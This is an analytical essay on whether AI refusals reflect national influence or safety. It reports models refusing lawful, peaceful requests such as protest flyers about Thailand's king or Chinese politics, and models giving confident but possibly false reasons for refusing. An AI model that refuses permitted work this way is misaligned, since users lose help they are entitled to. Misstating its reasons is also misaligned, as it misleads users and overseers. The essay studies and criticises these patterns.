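Checking whether a restriction ends when the hazard does helps distinguish national influence from a safety decision only if someone can remove the hazard. Nobody can remove the danger of biological weapons, so a permanent refusal to help make them is consistent with a safety policy.

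### What documents can add

Documents are most useful for establishing the order of events. Published behaviour rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, are dated, and so are published system prompts if the company keeps the old versions. If a rule against writing malware appeared a year before any official asked for one, the request didn't cause the rule. But a rule doesn't show why the company wrote it, and the model may not follow it.

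Reports of government requests would be more direct evidence. Google, Meta and X publish information about governments' requests to remove content. The Oversight Board says it is unclear how AI companies handle such demands or what principles they apply. Contracts can show what a government required as a customer, but the disclosures that M-26-04 lets American agencies request from vendors need not become public.

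Court cases can reveal documents that neither side would have published. In Anthropic's case in California, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had written the memo containing all their reasons after taking two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Reasons written down only after a decision are weaker evidence of why officials made it. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and had recorded no supply chain risk from the company before March 2, 2026. At the February meeting where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not describe its models as unsafe.

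The appeals court in Washington interpreted the dispute differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. The memo also described an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. The Pentagon took this as a sign that the company might stop its software from working, but Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The law the court applied covers any manipulation that denies a product's function, and the majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A court record can therefore contain good evidence of motive even when the ruling doesn't depend on it.

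Some lawsuits end before a court examines the evidence. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June export controls but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Secrecy limits all of these sources. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter in June, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the government does not make such letters public. The article's guess was that the order rested on a power concerning weapons of mass destruction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) later reported that the letter instead cited interim controls on emerging technologies and the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as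 China and Russia might obtain the models. Until then, outsiders couldn't say which hazard the order was meant to address. Secrecy orders can also forbid a company to mention a request at all. American companies, for instance, may report national security demands for their users' data only in broad ranges. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that no government contacted it.

Leaks fill some of these gaps. A leaked document is usually better evidence than an anonymous recollection, because reporters can quote its exact terms. Reuters saw the letter that lifted the June controls, and Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that it lets the department reimpose them if Anthropic fails "to adhere to its commitments".

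Employees can also testify openly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Whistleblowers who reveal private instructions take a bigger risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it would rarely protect those who report a slant towards a government.

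A model's own explanation of a refusal is the easiest evidence to get and among the least reliable. The Oversight Board warns that models give such reasons confidently whether or not they are true. When DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to write a flyer against the Saudi government, it mentioned norms against "interference in sovereign states". Non-interference is a well-known principle of Chinese foreign policy, so the phrase could be a reason to search the training data for Chinese influence, but it isn't evidence that the search would find any.

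### The Oversight Board's disclosure proposals

The Oversight Board wants companies to produce better records routinely. It proposes that they:

- publish and explain their responses to government requests that affect a model's answers, at every stage from training to use by the public;
- publish a policy for handling demands that conflict with international human rights law;
- tell users when a law, a company policy, a formal request or informal pressure has blocked or influenced an answer, and name the country and the restriction;
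- look for restrictions on speech that a model has learned unintentionally;
- explain their approach to safety to the businesses and governments that build on their models.

Social media offers a partial precedent. Since 2024, on the Board's recommendation, Meta has told users when it removes a post because of a government request. Suzor, who led the Board's research, adds in *An Export We Don't Want* that independent experts should assess the models continuously. Suzor also thinks many of the refusals could result from inadequate checks by the companies rather than deliberate censorship.

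The most serious objection is that a company may not know why its model refused. When Meta removes a post, it can look up the rule or request behind the decision, but a refusal learned in post-training leaves no such record. If companies told their models to name the government responsible, the models might name one that had no part in the refusal. Companies could instead show a notice when a filter or written rule blocks an answer, since software can log that. For refusals learned in training, they could publish test results for each country.

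Companies could also object that disclosure may break secrecy laws or help attackers. Delaying reports and publishing only totals would partly address the objection about secrecy laws. The objection about attackers is reasonable for filters on hacking or biology, but disclosing that a model avoids criticising a king wouldn't help attackers.

Governments might respond by replacing written requests with phone calls. The Board's proposal covers informal pressure, but companies and officials will disagree about what counts as pressure. The White House, for example, described its reviews of new models as voluntary.

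Voluntary disclosure also puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because a company that reports 50 requests looks more compliant than one that reports none. A law could require every company to report, but the agency enforcing it would gain power over the companies. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) supports the Board's report and contrasts it with a policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. The statement concerns companies that "surreptitiously" train models to give ideologically distorted answers, but Calvert notes that all but one of its examples are hypothetical. Letting an agency decide which answers are distorted raises the same worry about political discretion as the bias rules for government purchases.

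### Combining the evidence

Several pieces of weak evidence can point in different directions, and Bayes' rule shows how to combine them. It multiplies the odds of an explanation by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ chance of it if the explanation is false)

Suppose a model declines to describe weaknesses in its home country's air defences. Either a national interest made a difference, or the developer would have adopted the same restriction for safety reasons whatever its government wanted. Suppose also that similar past cases suggest odds of 1 to 4 for national influence, a probability of 20%.

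An investigator then finds that the model readily describes the same weaknesses in a rival country's air defences. Suppose we expect such unequal treatment in 50% of cases with national influence and 10% of cases without it. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the odds of national influence rise to 5 to 4, a probability of about 56%.

Next, the investigator finds that the developer published its policy on air defences before its first contact with the government. If this would happen in 20% of cases with national influence and 60% of cases without it, the ratio is 1/3. The odds fall to 5 to 12, and the probability of national influence is 5 ÷ 17, or about 29%.

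These ratios are judgements, and the probability depends heavily on them. It would be 14% with a ratio of 2 for the unequal treatment, and 45% with a ratio of 10. If officials could easily have spoken to the developer without leaving a record, the date of the policy is almost no evidence either way, so its ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays near 56%.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know which explanation is true. Suppose a second laboratory repeats the comparison with the same prompts and gets the same result. Counting this as another ratio of 5 would raise the probability from 29% to 68%, but the second test adds nothing if it was bound to agree with the first. Ten news stories that all rely on one anonymous official create the same problem.

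The calculation is most useful for finding where people disagree. If two people accept the same facts but reach 14% and 45%, they can see that they disagree about how often a safety policy alone would treat two countries unequally, and they can measure how often that happens.

### Three cases

The next table applies the five questions to three real cases.

| Question | Refusals to criticise Thailand's king | Access order of June 2026 | Political refusals in Chinese models |
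|---|---|---|---|
| What decides strictness? | Partly the danger to users | Nationality as well as danger | Relevance to the Communist Party's rule |
| Equal cases alike? | No | Allies and rivals alike, but not Americans | No |
| What came before it? | Unknown | A report of a hazard, then a government letter | A national law and a technical standard |
| Equally capable rivals? | Some never refuse | GPT-5.5 did not face it | American models refuse far less |
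| Ends with the hazard? | Untested | Yes, with conditions | No clear hazard to fix |
| Most likely explanation | Caution about a foreign law | Security and national advantage together | The interests of the state and the Party |

User safety is a serious alternative to national influence as an explanation for why models refuse to criticize Thailand's king. Thai law punishes insults to the king with up to 15 years in prison, and it can apply to what people do abroad. In 2011, a Thai court imprisoned Joe Gordon, an American citizen who had translated parts of a banned biography of the king and posted them online while living in Colorado. Most of the models that the Oversight Board tested also refused to write protest flyers more often than satirical limericks, which would fit an effort to protect users from the risks of a public protest.

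But the refusals don't consistently match the danger to the user. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Thailand's king and wrote four of five against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, although Saudi Arabia also imprisons critics. If the refusals were meant only to protect the user, the model could instead explain the risk and let the user decide.

One way to separate the explanations is to request material that is dangerous for the user but doesn't criticise any government, such as a flyer naming the leaders of a drug cartel. A model that refuses in order to protect its users should be just as likely to refuse this request. If it readily writes the flyer, protection is a less convincing explanation for its refusals about the king.

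There is no public evidence that Thai officials asked any of these companies for anything. Concern for users, or caution learned from the training text, explains the refusals at least as well as a wish to please the Thai government. Thai law probably still shapes the refusals, because without it there would be much less danger to guard against. Under the counterfactual definition, they are therefore partly an effect of the interests the law protects, even if the developer was thinking only of the user.

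The security concern behind the June 2026 access order was probably real, since the order followed a report of a jailbreak and ended once a new filter blocked the technique. But by Anthropic's criteria, the jailbreak would score low on what it added to existing tools and higher on ease of use.

The nationality rule is harder to explain by safety alone. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, but the order named only foreigners. It also covered people who would have used the models for defence. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a licence requirement that reaches every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The department may have had a practical reason, since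 it could use export controls immediately, and they apply only to exports and foreigners.

The government's choice of company also needs explaining. According to CEPA, a think tank, the government had reviewed and cleared Fable 5 before launch, and was already in a separate legal fight with Anthropic. Just Security mentions speculation that officials were targeting the company. But an official said other companies would not face the same controls because Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw, according to GMT8 Press' *The US government has no intention of expanding export controls against Anthropic*. Anthropic disputes that account. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that the department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", the Miami Herald reported. The second aim is a national interest that goes beyond preventing harm.

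American courts have a test for mixed motives. To prove retaliation, a company must show that its protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the penalty, as AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains. Under the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Mt. Healthy*, the government can still win by proving that it would have imposed the penalty anyway. For the June order, the question is whether a company on good terms with the administration would have received the same letter. The closest comparison is OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 when officials asked. That suggests the concern about hacking didn't depend on a quarrel with Anthropic. But OpenAI got an informal request before launch, so the comparison can't show how officials would have treated a friendlier company whose model was already public.

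Asking which motive explains each part of the order is more useful than dividing the whole order into percentages of safety and national interest, which nobody can sensibly do. Concern about hacking explains why the order covered only Anthropic's most capable models. National interest, or the limits of export law, explains why it named foreigners. The quarrel with Anthropic might explain why officials acted so abruptly, but the evidence for that is circumstantial.

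**Political refusals in Chinese models.** This is the clearest of the three cases. The law names the state's interests, the technical standard includes tests for them, and the models' refusals on paired prompts match them. The requests in those prompts were lawful and peaceful, so it is hard to say what harm a refusal prevents.

The models are much more likely to help organise a protest in Canada than one in China, even though either could turn violent. This weakens the argument the Chinese government would make, that its rules keep people safe by protecting social stability. The smaller gap in American models suggests that danger to users in China explains only part of the difference. That danger doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 gives official Chinese answers about Taiwan to someone running its weights offline in another country.

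This conclusion applies to the general pattern. A particular refusal may instead come from a mistake or from the ordinary safety rules that Chinese developers also follow on subjects such as personal data.

### When national influence is wrong

Finding national influence doesn't show that anyone has done anything wrong. Few people would object if a ministry paid for a model to learn a minority language, or if a parliament banned models from helping to make nerve gas. Whether influence is acceptable depends on who authorised it, whether people can find out about it, whom it affects and how much it restricts.

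The main argument for national control over AI is democratic. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to "your commander-in-chief". Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that the US government would have to take charge of the most advanced AI work because a private company should not control a technology of such military importance.

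The argument is persuasive for how an elected government uses its own army, but much weaker for what voters may read about that government. The American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn argued in 1948 that citizens who govern themselves must be able to hear every view on public questions, so their government may not choose which views they hear. An election gives a government authority only if voters were free to hear the case against it. A government that biases a chatbot in its own favour therefore undermines the source of its authority, even if it won the last election fairly.

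Philosophers disagree about whether a state must also stay neutral between its citizens' beliefs. John Rawls held in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all free and equal citizens could reasonably accept. On that view, a state should not use a model to promote one religion or philosophy of life. Joseph Raz rejected this kind of neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and argued that governments may encourage valuable ways of living. Raz would allow a state to fund a model that teaches its country's music and literature. But he also held that manipulation, like coercion, subjects one person's will to another's, so even his more permissive theory does not support concealed slant.

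Leaving models entirely to companies isn't neutral either, because companies build in their own values. Lawfare describes the government's worry that Anthropic might put undisclosed limits into its products to enforce a private view of morality, endangering soldiers and civilians. That is a fair objection to hidden limits, but Anthropic had written its two limits on military use into its terms. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the Washington case, called this "honest and upfront enforcement". She also warned that under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could give the next supplier the same choice, to agree or become a security threat.

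In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only while its principle stayed secret. A private instruction to praise the government fails this test, because people who knew about it would discount the praise. Keeping the questions in a hacking test secret can pass, because officials can openly explain the rule and the reasons for it without revealing the questions.

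A government has less authority to influence what a model tells people in other countries, because those people can't vote in its elections. China defends its internet rules by citing "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state governs the internet within its own territory. Under that principle, China has no authority over what a Malaysian student reads in a Malaysian chatbot.

A dispute in the ethics of immigration also applies to restrictions on access. Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a state owes a democratic justification to everyone it coerces, including the foreigners it keeps out. David Miller replied that closing one country's border is not coercion, because it blocks one option and leaves others open. Miller's reply fits the June order fairly well, since foreigners lost Fable 5 but could still use Opus 4.8 and other companies' models. It would fit a permanent ban less well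 if no other model were comparable. It also fails for concealed slant, because people can't switch models to avoid something they don't know about.

Human rights law combines several of these concerns in one standard. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict that freedom only if the restriction is set out in a clear and accessible law (legality), serves a purpose the covenant allows, such as national security or the rights of others (legitimate aim), and is the mildest measure that would achieve that purpose (necessity).

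Thailand's law against insulting the king fails this standard, because the UN Human Rights Committee regards laws that penalise criticism of the authorities as incompatible with the covenant. China's rules are public, which counts in their favour, but terms such as "core socialist values" are vague. Stopping people from writing a peaceful petition is also hard to justify as necessary for public order. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so criticism of its rules under this standard is more moral than legal.

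The June order is a harder case, partly because it is unclear whether the right to seek information includes access to a particular AI model. National security is a legitimate aim. But the order is weak on legality, because the government kept the letter private and had earlier interpreted the law differently. Mayer Brown cites three published opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which the department advised that remote access to software was not an export, and a bill in Congress that would give the department power over such access. Necessity is also doubtful. Two weeks later the department approved a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, so a narrower rule was possible, although perhaps the department could not have written one on the first evening.

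The covenant binds governments, not companies. Under the UN's non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should look for ways to respect human rights when local law conflicts with those rights. Social media companies sometimes do this by blocking a post only in the country whose law forbids it. An AI company could do the same with a filter for users in Thailand, but not with a refusal trained into the weights, because that would apply in every country.
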